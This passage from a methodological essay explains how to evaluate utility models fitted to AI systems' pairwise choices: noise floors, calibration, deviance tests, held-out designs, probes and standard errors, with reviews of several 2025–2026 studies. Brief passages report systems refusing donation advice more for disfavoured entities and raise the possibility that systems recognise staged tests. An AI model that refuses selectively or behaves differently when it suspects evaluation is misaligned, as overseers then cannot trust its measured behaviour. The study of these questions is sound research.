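Model A scores 1 and model B scores −1.20. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, call this kind of ratio a model's completeness and use it to judge economic theories. They argue that a raw score means little unless you know the best possible score. For example, 55% accuracy would be excellent for predicting the direction of a share price but terrible for predicting the motion of the Earth. They found that a leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95% complete, even though its mean squared error of 67.38 looks large. The best model they tested of how people try to produce random sequences was only 24% complete.

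The reported results for GPT-4o put limits on its noise floor. Its average confidence was 90.3%. If every pair had split 90.3% to 9.7%, the entropy would be 0.318. If 19.4% of pairs had split evenly and the rest had been unanimous, the average confidence would be the same but the entropy would be only 0.134. The highest possible pseudo R² on those answers is therefore between 0.54 and 0.81. A utility model with a pseudo R² of 0.5 would be nearly perfect in the first case but could improve a lot in the second, so researchers should compute the floor pair by pair.

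### Estimating the floor from 20 answers

Putting each pair's choice frequency into the entropy formula and averaging the results gives a log-loss floor that is too low. If a system is indifferent, its 20 answers will often split 12–8 or 13–7 by chance, which makes it look more predictable than it is. Errors in the other direction can't compensate, because no split looks less predictable than 10–10.

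With $n$ answers per pair, the estimated floor is too low by about $1/(2n)$ on average, or 0.025 for 20 answers. In the two-pair example, it would average 0.416 instead of 0.443, and a perfect model would get a rescaled score of about 0.90. For a system that answers at random, the estimated floor would be about 0.667 instead of 0.693, so the answers would seem partly predictable when they are not.

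A standard correction adds $1/(2n)$ to the entropy of every pair whose answers weren't unanimous. This removes nearly all the bias for the kayak but only about half of it for the apartment, where the 20 answers are often unanimous even though the true probability is 95%.

Another method is to predict one half of a pair's answers from the other half. Fudenberg and colleagues use an algorithm of this type, called Table Lookup, which predicts each case from the average result of identical cases in the training data. Here, researchers would calculate a choice frequency from the first five answers in each order, then compute its log loss on the remaining ten. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the probability, so this floor comes out too high on average. Fudenberg and colleagues warn that their method needs many observations of each distinct case. The previous method's estimate is too low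 on average, so the true floor lies, on average, between the two. If the two estimates are close, it hardly matters which one researchers use.

If the first half of the answers is unanimous, the predicted probability is 100%, and one exception in the second half makes the loss infinite. The usual solution is to add half an answer to each option's count before computing the frequency. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) does this with four answers per question, so a 4–0 result becomes 4.5 to 0.5, or 90%. All four answers agreed on 73% to 79% of questions, so the strongest preferences were compressed to about 90%. The maximum is 95.5% with ten answers and 97.6% with 20.

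None of this is necessary for researchers who can read the answer probabilities from the network itself, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* does.

### Calibration

Log loss combines every kind of error into one number. A calibration table helps to find out what kind of errors a utility model makes. For each held-out pair, researchers take the outcome that the model favours and the probability that the model gave it. They sort the pairs into groups by this probability, then compare the average prediction in each group with the average choice frequency. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs:

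| Predicted probability | Pairs | Average prediction | Average choice frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 120 | 55% | 54% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 65% | 61% |
| 70–80% | 150 | 75% | 69% |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 78% |
| 90–100% | 400 | 97% | 92% |

This model is overconfident, since in every row the choice frequency is closer to 50% than the prediction is. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the two weighted by the number of pairs, is 4.9 percentage points.

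In a Thurstonian model, shrinking all the differences between mean utilities by a quarter, with the choice spreads unchanged, would bring the predictions close to the last column. Overconfidence this uniform does little harm to an exchange rate, because two outcomes with equal utility still have equal utility after the shrinking. A gap confined to one kind of outcome, such as those involving money, would be more worrying, so it's worth making separate tables for the kinds of outcome that matter to the conclusions.

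The last column must contain choice frequencies rather than majority labels. If a system chooses the kayak in 60% of answers and the model predicts 60%, the prediction is exactly right, but a majority label turns the 60% into 100% and makes the model appear underconfident. *DualEval* (2026), which estimates the ability of language models and the difficulty of test questions together, reports a calibration error of 0.01 to 0.03 when its predicted preference probabilities are compared with target probabilities, and 0.07 to 0.16 when the same targets are rounded to a win or a loss.

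A model can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to distinguish near-indifference from a strong preference. Suppose model C predicts 75% for both the kayak and the apartment. It is perfectly calibrated because the average choice frequency of the two pairs is also 75%, but it misses the difference between them. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts that only repeat an event's overall frequency.

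*Calibration in Context* (2026) separates the two properties by writing the expected value of a proper score as

$$\text{score}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{discrimination}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty is the score for predicting the overall frequency every time. Discrimination is the improvement available from the differences between a model's predictions, once each prediction has been replaced by the frequency that goes with it. For the Brier score, uncertainty is 0.1875 in the two-pair example, and the models compare as follows:

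| Model | Predictions | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% and 95% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.1475 |
| B | 95% and 55% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.3075 |
| C | 75% and 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |

Model B separates the two pairs as well as model A does, and its only fault is its probabilities. Model C gives sensible probabilities but does not separate the pairs at all. With real data, recalibration could help a model like B but not one like C.

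### Testing for misfit with the deviance

A utility model with 1,000 parameters fitted to nearly 9,000 choice frequencies will never match them all. Some of the mismatch is sampling noise, because each pair has only 20 answers. The deviance test checks whether the mismatch is larger than noise alone would produce.

The comparison is with a saturated model, which has one free probability per pair and so reproduces every choice frequency exactly. The deviance is twice the difference in log-likelihood:

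$$D=2\sum_{(x,y)}n_{xy}\left[f_{xy}\log\frac{f_{xy}}{p_{xy}}+(1-f_{xy})\log\frac{1-f_{xy}}{1-p_{xy}}\right]$$

Suppose the kayak won 11 of its 20 answers and the apartment won 19 of its 20. Model A's deviance is then 0, model C's is 9.5 and model B's is 43.9. With two pairs, a model whose predictions were correct and fixed in advance would have a deviance above 6.0 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects models B and C after 40 answers.

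When researchers fit the model to the same answers, the reference distribution is chi-squared, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of pairs minus the number of free parameters. Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, developed a closely related test for the Thurstonian model with equal spreads. With $k$ items and answers on every pair, Mosteller's test has $(k-1)(k-2)/2$ degrees of freedom, which is the number of pairs minus the $k-1$ free means.

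The data in *How AI Systems Think About Education* would suit such a test because they cover all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios. The study measured fit by accuracy. With a separate mean and spread for each scenario, the model has 286 free parameters, which leaves 10,010 degrees of freedom. If the utility model were right, the deviance would be close to 10,010 and would exceed about 10,240 only 5% of the time.

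The chi-squared distribution poorly approximates the distribution of the deviance when many pairs are nearly unanimous. With 20 answers, a pair with a true probability of 55% adds about 1.0 to the deviance on average, but a pair at 99.9% adds only 0.16. A system with many nearly unanimous pairs can therefore have a deviance well below the degrees of freedom, which could hide misfit on other pairs. To account for this, researchers draw new answers from the fitted probabilities, refit the model, compute the deviance, and repeat this several hundred times. They then compare the real deviance with the simulated ones.

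Simulation can also account for systems that favour one letter, by drawing the answers for each order separately. If a system always answers "A" on a close pair, the split is exactly 10–10 every time, which is less variation than coin flips would show.

The other complication is that a large dataset makes the test extremely sensitive. A deviance of 12,000 on the education data would decisively reject the utility model. But the excess of about 2,000 is spread over 102,960 answers, so the log loss is only 0.01 higher than a correct model would achieve, which most uses of the utilities could tolerate. The excess per answer is therefore more informative than whether the test rejects the model.

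*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) studies models in which one fixed curve turns differences in utility into choice probabilities, and how small a departure from them a test can detect. With $n$ outcomes and $k$ comparisons of every pair, the smallest detectable departure is proportional to $1/\sqrt{nk}$. Doubling the number of outcomes therefore improves the test as much as doubling the comparisons per pair, but it roughly quadruples the total number of questions instead of doubling it.

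### Equal or unequal choice spreads

In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone described a criterion for deciding whether each outcome needs its own choice spread. For 500 outcomes, the equal-spread model has 499 free parameters and the unequal-spread model has 998. The larger model always fits its own data at least as well, so that fit alone can't show whether the separate spreads are needed.

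The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) add a penalty for parameters:

$$\text{AIC}=-2\log L+2k\qquad\text{BIC}=-2\log L+k\log n$$

Here $k$ is the number of free parameters and $n$ is the number of observations, and lower values are better. Allowing unequal spreads therefore lowers AIC if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 499. With about 179,300 answers, a gain of that size improves log loss by only 0.003.

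BIC requires a larger rise in log-likelihood, and how much larger depends on what counts as an observation. The log-likelihood must rise by 3,018 if each answer is an observation, or by 2,271 if each pair is. SAS uses the number of respondents, which makes sense for a survey of people. But a study of one AI system has only one respondent, so the penalty would be zero because $\log 1=0$.

AIC tends to favour extra parameters too readily here because it treats all 20 answers on a pair as separate evidence, although an error in a utility model's prediction for the pair affects all 20. A common correction divides the gain in log-likelihood by the deviance per degree of freedom. If that ratio were 3, the gain would have to exceed 1,497 instead of 499.

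Both criteria also penalize every parameter equally, regardless of how much flexibility it adds. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, tested how this affects model selection by generating data from the less flexible of two theories of how people value gambles, each with two parameters. AIC and BIC selected the correct theory only 48% of the time, and cross-validation, which scores predictions on held-out data, selected it 68% of the time. A criterion that measures flexibility directly, by how well a theory can fit all possible datasets, selected it 99% of the time.

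Something similar could happen with choice spreads. An outcome that loses almost every comparison, such as the asteroid impact, provides little information about its spread, so its spread parameter adds less flexibility than counting it as a full parameter implies. Cueva found that poorly determined parameters can also make held-out predictions unstable, which leads cross-validation to reject a correct theory.

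Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose. Held-out log loss is the right criterion for predicting choices, because a correct model with badly estimated parameters predicts worse. Researchers can fit both versions to the same 8,965 pairs, score them on the same held-out pairs, and compute an interval for the difference that allows for pairs sharing outcomes. But if they want to interpret the spreads as a property of the AI system, a better held-out score for the equal-spread model doesn't prove that the spreads are equal, because there may be too little data to estimate 500 spreads well.

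The same approach works for comparing the Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry models, neither of which is a special case of the other. *Statistical Comparison of Non-Nested Probabilistic Discrete Choice Models* proposes comparing such models with a pseudo R² corrected for the number of parameters. The results in its simulations were encouraging when the choice probabilities of the models being compared differed by at least 10–15%. A normal curve and a suitably scaled logistic curve never differ by more than about one percentage point, so with equal spreads it will rarely be clear from the answers which model is better.

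### Objections to log loss

Log loss has no upper limit. Suppose a utility model gives a choice a probability of one in a billion, and the system makes that choice once in 20 answers. The average log loss on that pair is about 1.04, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50%. The Brier score is 0.05, close to the 0.0475 for predicting the observed rate of 5%. A few pairs like this can decide which of two models has the lower log loss, even if they come from stray replies.

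Still, the utility model in this example was wrong by a factor of 50 million, and someone who relies on large differences in utility should want to know that. The Brier score is the better choice if the difference between 95% and 100% doesn't matter in practice. Researchers can also limit predictions to a range such as 0.1% to 99.9% before computing log loss. The limits affect the result, so researchers should set them in advance and report them. The simplest option is to report both scores, as *RCProb* does, since the Brier score needs no limits.

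A log loss of 0.443 is also hard to interpret, but two conversions help. Raising $e$ to the power of minus the log loss gives the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the system's actual choices. This is 64% for model A, 37% for model B and 50% for a coin flip. Dividing the log loss by 0.693 gives the average number of bits needed to record each answer with a code based on the model's predictions. Cueva interprets economic models in this way. Each answer takes 0.64 bits with model A and 1.43 bits with model B, compared with 1 bit without a model.

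Researchers sometimes fit a model with log loss but report a different measure, perhaps because log loss is unfamiliar. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly, using log loss on the assembly's vote shares. They reported a rise in accuracy from 73.2% to 90.6%. That figure doesn't show whether the retrained model also matched the size of the majorities, as it was trained to do.

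The strongest objection to log loss is that it isn't comparable across datasets. A value of 0.45 is almost perfect if the noise floor is 0.443 but poor if the floor is 0.1. The Brier score has the same weakness. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models will answer correctly, notes that always predicting the overall success rate $q$ gives a Brier score of $q(1-q)$, so the scale changes with the success rate. Rescaling the loss relative to a coin flip and the noise floor removes much of the problem, but not all. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a theory's completeness, like its accuracy, changes with the mix of cases in the test. It is therefore safest to compare two AI systems when both have answered the same pairs and each has its own noise floor.

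### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does a single ordering account for most of the choices? | Accuracy |
| Which of two utility models gives better probabilities on the same pairs? | Held-out log loss or Brier score |
| How close is a utility model to the best possible predictions? | Score rescaled between coin and noise floor |
| Does a predicted 80% correspond to about 80% of answers? | Calibration table |
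| Is the mismatch larger than sampling noise? | Deviance, with simulated answers as the reference |
| Do separate choice spreads improve predictions? | Held-out log loss, with AIC or BIC as a quick check |

Pseudo R² is not in the table because, with a coin flip as the baseline, it contains the same information as log loss, and readers may mistakenly compare it with ordinary R² because of its name.

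These distinctions would help interpret results like those in *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, which fits Bradley–Terry models to contests between values. Held-out accuracy ranged from 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 88.1% for xAI's Grok-4. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, compared with 92.0% in *Utility Engineering*. GPT-4o's choices between values may be close calls, in which case a floor of about 0.65 and a log loss just above it would mean that the ranking is nearly as good as possible. A floor of 0.3 with the same log loss would mean that GPT-4o chooses consistently, but in a pattern that a single ranking doesn't capture.

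## What a held-out test can and cannot show

GPT-4o's much lower accuracy on values than on outcomes may also reflect what the researchers withheld. Mazeika and colleagues withheld pairs of sentences, and each sentence had already appeared in many other pairs. Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, withheld entire chat questions. A held-out test only supports predictions about cases like the ones it withholds, and four kinds are worth separating:

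| Withheld from the fit | What success supports |
|---|---|
| Pairs of known outcomes | One set of utilities accounts for most choices among these outcomes |
| Whole outcomes | Some rule predicts the utilities of outcomes nobody has asked about |
| Question wordings | The utilities don't depend on one way of asking |
| Other kinds of behaviour | The utilities help to predict what the system does when nobody asks for its preference |

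A model that passes one of these tests may still fail another. For example, a utility model can order 500 outcomes perfectly and still predict nothing about a 501st, because it has no parameter for that outcome.

### Accuracy on the pairs used for fitting

Some studies hold out no data. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Daniel Autenrieth used the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on all 10,296 pairs of teaching scenarios both to fit the utilities and to compute their accuracy. The utilities agreed with the model's answers on 9,554 pairs, or 92.79%. This in-sample figure measures how well the utilities reproduce the answers they were fitted to, although the study calls it "predictive power".

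In-sample accuracy is too high because the fit adapts to chance results as well as real preferences. The excess depends on the number of pairs per outcome. The table shows what in-sample accuracy would be if the answers were coin flips, with randomly chosen pairs, equal choice spreads and ties dropped. Held-out accuracy would be 50% in every row.

| Pairs per outcome | In-sample accuracy on coin flips |
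|---|---|
| 2 (the first round in *Utility Engineering*) | Up to almost 100% |
| 36 (the average in its final fit) | About 59% |
| 143 (the education study) | About 55% |

The figure in the first row is so high because pairs form closed rings, such as kayak–horse–apartment–kayak, when each outcome appears in exactly two of them. Some ordering of the outcomes agrees with every majority in a ring unless each outcome beats the next all the way around, which is rare in a long ring. With 143 pairs per outcome, the model can adapt much less to the particular pairs, so the education study's accuracy is probably too high by a few percentage points at most.

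Ties have a larger effect on this figure. Autenrieth reports that 1,018 pairs split 5–5, which leaves 9,278 pairs with a majority. Since 9,554 pairs were counted as correct, the study must have included at least 276 ties among them. If it counted half of the 1,018 ties as correct, the utilities ordered about 97.5% of the remaining pairs correctly. Withholding a tenth of the pairs from fitting would have given a proper test and still left enough data, because each scenario would have appeared in about 129 of the fitted pairs.

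### Repeated random splits

Hua and colleagues used an existing dataset of 43,960 chat questions, each of which gives an AI system a chance to express two of 3,302 values, such as "legal justice" and "experience sharing". An automated grader scored how strongly each reply expressed the two values. Hua and colleagues treated each question as a contest between the two values and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, with an extra term for questions whose phrasing favours one value. They then randomly split the contests into 90% for fitting and 10% for testing, and repeated this 50 times.

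They used the repeated splits to compute confidence intervals. For comparison, the last column below gives the textbook 95% interval for a single split, assuming that all 4,396 withheld contests count.

| AI system | Accuracy | Textbook interval for one split |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 62.4% | 61.0–63.8% |
| o3 | 62.6% | 61.2–64.0% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% | 62.5–65.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6% | 84.6–86.6% |
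| Grok-4 | 88.1% | 87.1–89.1% |

Repeating the split makes the result depend less on which contests end up in the test, but it doesn't create new data. Fifty splits produce about 220,000 test results from only 43,960 contests, so each contest counts about five times. Treating the splits as independent would give GPT-4o a standard error of about 0.10 percentage points. Even if every contest were independent, the correct figure would be at least 0.23 percentage points.

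This is also a harder test than withholding pairs of fixed sentences. The values in a withheld contest appear in other contests, but the chat question is new, and each value appears in only about 27 contests on average. Low accuracy could therefore mean that a system's values conflict, that a label like "legal justice" covers very different situations, or that there is too little data per value.

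### Withholding whole outcomes

Predicting the utility of a new outcome requires information about that outcome. One source is the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a text. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the weights chosen to predict some quantity.

Mazeika and colleagues trained probes on three Llama models to predict each outcome's mean utility and variance from the activations that outcome produced. They checked how well the predicted utilities accounted for each model's pairwise choices. Accuracy was near chance for the smallest model, which has about 1 billion parameters, and approached that of the ordinary Thurstonian fit for the largest, which has 70 billion. They took this as evidence that large models represent utility internally.

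They trained the probes on the same preference data as before and scored them on pairs, which suggests that they withheld pairs rather than whole outcomes. This matters because the largest model has 8,192 activations per layer and there are only 500 outcomes, so an unrestricted probe has enough weights to reproduce any list of 500 utilities, even a random one. It would match the Thurstonian fit on held-out pairs even if nothing in the network represented utility.

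The smallest model's result is some evidence against this explanation. That model has 2,048 activations per layer, also more than 500, so its probe could have memorised the utilities too, yet the probe stayed near chance. But small models also make less coherent choices, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) withheld whole outcomes in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. The outcomes were tasks, such as maths problems or requests for fiction, and the AI system chose which of two tasks to complete. The researchers trained a probe on 4,000 tasks, tuned it on another 1,000, and tested it on a further 1,000. The utilities of the test tasks came from a separate round of choices. In a stricter test, they withheld every task on a given topic.

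| AI system | Correlation, new tasks | Correlation, new topic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

To compare these figures with accuracy, suppose that the predicted and fitted utilities follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation $r$. The probe then orders a random pair correctly with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}+\arcsin(r)/\pi$, which is 83% and 89% for new tasks, and 81% and 84% for new topics.

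The topic test is useful because a random split puts similar items in both the training and test sets. For example, the list in *Utility Engineering* includes both "You receive $10" and "You receive $500,000", and a probe trained on several sums of money will easily predict the utility of another. But a probe could still pass the topic test by detecting what a task is about instead of how much the system favours it. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the output of a separate network that only encodes the text. The probes trained on the AI systems' activations did better, so those activations contain information about preference that the text encoding lacks.

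Asking the system to play a different character is a bigger change than rewording the question. When Gilg and colleagues instructed Gemma to adopt an "evil" persona, its new utilities correlated at −0.146 with its usual ones. Held-out accuracy under the default prompt therefore does not show what a system will choose under a very different one.

### Free-text answers and advice

If utilities describe something more general than replies of "A" or "B", they should predict other behaviour too. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with free-text questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the system would save from a fire. They counted how often the system named the option with the highest fitted utility. The share rose with capability and exceeded 60% for the largest models.

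The 60% match rate shouldn't be compared with GPT-4o's 92.0% accuracy on pairs. A random pick from ten paintings would match the highest utility only 10% of the time, so 60% could be a strong result. The rate also depends on how close the best options are in utility, since a system that follows its utilities with some noise will often name a close second. The question still asks the system to choose between outcomes, so the test covers a new format more than a new kind of behaviour.

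In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five AI systems from two developers to choose between 72 entities and converted the choices to Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. They then measured, in separate conversations, how the systems treated the same entities when helping a user.

| Behaviour | Relation to preference |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to donate to | Rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five systems |
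| Advice on dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities, 0.57 to 0.83 in all five |
| Accuracy on reading questions, where correct answers earn the entity a donation | 0.55 and 0.64 in two systems, −0.24 in one, no significant relation in two |
| Success on longer tasks with tools | No significant difference in any system |

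The results for advice are very strong, perhaps partly because asking which entity deserves a donation resembles asking which entity the system prefers. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the systems to use their own preferences.

Even the significant effects on performance were small. In the system with the correlation of 0.64, accuracy on the reading questions was 88.9% for the least-preferred entities and 89.5% for the most-preferred. The negative correlation in another system did not meet the study's preregistered threshold on the main set of questions but met it on a second set. Slama and colleagues warn that they could have missed small effects on the longer tasks because they tested only ten entities per system.

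*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models fitted only to answers about preferences can predict what AI systems do in the final round of a game, when there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the system's own monetary payoff. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environmental outcome varied in size with the game and the AI system.

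Hua and colleagues checked their value rankings against longer conversations run by an automated auditor. On 20 pairs of values, the rankings predicted better than chance which value each of four systems would express more strongly. They had picked pairs with large predicted differences, so the test gives little evidence about pairs with small ones. When they rewrote borderline requests to appeal to a system's highest-ranked values, the systems overall refused them as often as the originals.

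### Rewards that the system prefers don't improve its writing

Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether utilities act as incentives in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities for seven AI systems in each of four domains. Three domains concerned lives saved, grouped by religion, animal species or country, and the fourth concerned political policies. For each fit, they withheld 5% of the pairs (between 459 and 701), but they did not withhold any outcome entirely. The utilities predicted the withheld choices well, with accuracy averaging 0.944 across the 28 fits and ranging from 0.889 to 1.000.

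They then asked each system to write for a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if its entry won. The two prompts in a comparison were identical except for the outcome. In one, it came from the top third of the system's own ranking, such as saving 60 giant pandas, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three other AI systems judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcome. The tasks were essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese.

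Zhou and Ackerman ran three more comparisons with the same tasks to check that the judges could detect better work at all. The table shows how often the first-named version won, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Essays | Abstracts | Reports | Translations | Overall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High- or low-utility reward | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Instruction to make a strong effort, or none | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
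| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Harmful reward, or none | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

A high-utility reward made no detectable difference overall, or in any of the 28 combinations of system and task. The interval limits how large a missed effect could be. At its upper end, the high-utility side wins 53.6% of the time, and that 3.6-point gain over half is less than a seventh of the gain from an effort instruction. The judges tied on 4,535 of the 8,400 pairs, so even a gain of that size would be small across all the texts.

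Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. If the rewards were too weak, larger utility gaps should have produced more wins, but they found no significant trend. If the systems were already writing as well as they could, effort instructions wouldn't have helped, but they did. The result also held when the systems reasoned before writing their essays, and in additional tests on coding, mathematics and image generation.

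The largest utility gaps may be an exception, since the high-utility side won 57.3% of comparisons in the top tenth of gaps. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same experiments, attributes this to the policy domain, where the systems seem to have written worse texts for policies they ranked very low. High-utility policies led to no better work than a prompt with no stated reward.

### Two readings of the gap

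Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes aren't evidence that those outcomes motivate a system. Their controls support this, since the judges could detect better work and the harmful rewards showed that text about consequences can affect its quality. A possible explanation from Slama and colleagues is that the preferences are associations learned from training data, which produce consistent rankings but have little effect on behaviour.

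But writing quality may not reveal a system's preferences. Developers train AI systems to be helpful whoever benefits, and Slama and colleagues suggest that this training could outweigh any effect of preferences on performance. A preference between two outcomes would then show up in what the system chooses or recommends, but not in how well it writes an essay about bike lanes. The results Slama and colleagues report fit this pattern.

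The effort comparison is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that a strong effort instruction made no difference on three standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, so the researchers looked for writing tasks where it did. The 76.8% is partly a result of that selection. It shows that the judges could recognise better work. But an instruction to write well acts on the text directly, whereas a reward affects it only if the system connects the quality of its text with the outcome.

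The drop in quality with harmful rewards shows that some such connection is possible. But these rewards included funding for bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups, and developers train systems not to help with such weapons. The drop could be a by-product of that training, or it could reflect a very low utility. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the harmful outcomes weren't chosen from the fitted rankings.

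A commenter on the post objected that the systems could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful rewards changed the writing in the same setting, and that the systems' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This answer is reasonable for the seven systems tested, but Zhou and Ackerman left out the most capable systems because of cost, and those may be better at recognising tests.

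So far, fitted utilities predict what an AI system will pick or recommend much better than how well it will do a task. An exchange rate between lives in two countries is therefore relevant to a system that advises donors, but it doesn't justify claiming that the system would write worse code for a charity it ranks low. A better test of motivation would give an agent a budget or a queue of requests, never mention preferences, and check whether its utilities predict whom it helps first.

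## Standard errors for utilities

A utility model can predict held-out choices well even when its estimate of a particular outcome's utility is uncertain. The standard error measures this uncertainty as the typical amount the estimate would change if researchers collected the answers again and refitted the model.

### Why the choice spread is not an error bar

As researchers collect more answers, the standard error of a mean utility shrinks towards zero, but the choice spread does not. Two invented pairs show how much these quantities can differ. The last column uses the standardised difference, which is the difference between two means divided by $\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$.

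| Pair | Answers | Variation in the choices | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak or horse | 1,400–600 | 30% go against the majority | 0.52, with a standard error of 0.03 |
| New York apartment or $10 | 20–0 | None | Anything above about 1.1 |

The system's answers about the kayak are inconsistent, but with 2,000 of them we can estimate very precisely how often it prefers the kayak. Its answers about the apartment are perfectly consistent, but they hardly constrain the size of its preference, because a standardised difference of 2 would produce 20 wins in a row 63% of the time and a difference of 5 would almost always do so.

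*Extracting Utility Functions from LLMs*, a tutorial that re-implements the method of Mazeika and colleagues, reports utilities to three decimal places without standard errors. For the language model Llama 3.2, the utilities range from −1.789 to 1.314, with winning $10 at 0.028 and a free lunch at 0.016. Without standard errors, we can't tell from these estimates whether the model prefers the $10 to the lunch.

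### One pair with 20 answers

Suppose a system chooses the kayak over the horse in 14 of 20 answers. The choice frequency is 70%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{20}}\approx 0.102$$

The Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for percentages, runs from 48% to 85%.

The standardised utility difference is the value of $z$ for which $\Phi(z)=0.70$, which is 0.52. We calculate its standard error with the delta method, which multiplies the standard error of the frequency by the slope of the function that converts the frequency to $z$. At 70%, that slope is 2.88, so the standard error is $0.102\times 2.88\approx 0.29$ and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.05 to 1.10.

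This interval includes zero, so 20 answers don't establish that the system prefers the kayak. At the upper end, the system would choose the kayak 86% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers, so the standard error of 0.03 in the table above required 2,000 answers.

### How linked pairs reduce the error

The kayak also appears in other pairs, which provide indirect evidence about how it compares with the horse. Suppose the system has compared both with a cloud storage account, again with 20 answers per pair, and that all choice spreads are equal. Adding the kayak's lead over the storage account to the storage account's lead over the horse gives a second estimate of the kayak's lead over the horse. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, $0.087+0.087=0.174$, so its standard error is 0.42.

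The indirect estimate is worse than the direct one but still useful. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives

$$\frac{1}{1/0.087+1/0.174}\approx 0.058$$

or a standard error of 0.24 instead of 0.29. Variances combine here exactly like electrical resistances: they add up along a chain, and parallel chains reduce the total.

In *Utility Engineering*, each outcome appears in about 36 pairs. If the network of pairs is well connected, the variance of the estimated difference between two utilities is roughly $2v/36$, where $v$ is the variance from a single pair. With $v=0.087$, the standard error is about 0.07, a quarter of the standard error from the direct pair alone.

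That is a best case, because it assumes that every pair is as informative as a 70–30 one, that the spreads are known, and that one set of utilities underlies all the choices. More lopsided pairs carry less information, and estimating 500 separate spreads from the same answers leaves less information for estimating the utilities.

### From curvature to a covariance matrix

Software usually computes standard errors from the shape of the log-likelihood near its maximum. If the log-likelihood falls steeply on either side of the best estimate, other values fit much worse, so the estimate is precise. If it is nearly flat, many values fit about equally well, so the estimate is imprecise.

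The second derivative measures this curvature. For a single pair with a standardised difference $d$, a choice probability $p=\Phi(d)$ and $n$ answers, its expected value is

$$-\frac{n\,\varphi(d)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve. With 14 wins in 20 answers, this is −11.5. The standard error is one over the square root of its size, $1/\sqrt{11.5}\approx 0.29$, the same as before.

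With many outcomes, the second derivatives form a matrix with a row and a column for each parameter. Negating this matrix gives the information matrix, whose inverse is the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the squared standard errors. The other entries are covariances, which show whether two estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction.

The inversion fails unless the zero and unit of the utilities are fixed, because changing either leaves the log-likelihood the same. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) handles this for a Bradley–Terry model by making the utilities sum to zero and inverting the matrix only within that constraint. It proves that the estimates then approach a normal distribution with this covariance as the number of comparisons grows and the number of items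 stays fixed. With 500 outcomes and 36 pairs for each, the normal approximation may be rough for some outcomes.

Once $\Sigma$ is available, the delta method gives a standard error for anything computed from the parameters. If $g$ is the quantity of interest and $\nabla g$ is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter,

$$\operatorname{Var}(g)\approx \nabla g^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\nabla g$$

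For example, a standardised difference of 0.52 with a standard error of 0.07 gives a predicted choice probability of 70%, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. The approximation treats $g$ as a straight line over the range of the error, so it can be very inaccurate for ratios, including exchange rates.

### The error of a difference

A utility's standard error can be calculated only after choosing a zero for the utility scale, and it depends on that choice. The table shows the standard errors under two common conventions for an example with three outcomes and 20 answers on each of the three pairs, split almost evenly within each pair.

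| Convention | Kayak | Horse | Cloud storage | Kayak minus storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities sum to zero | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Horse set to zero | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

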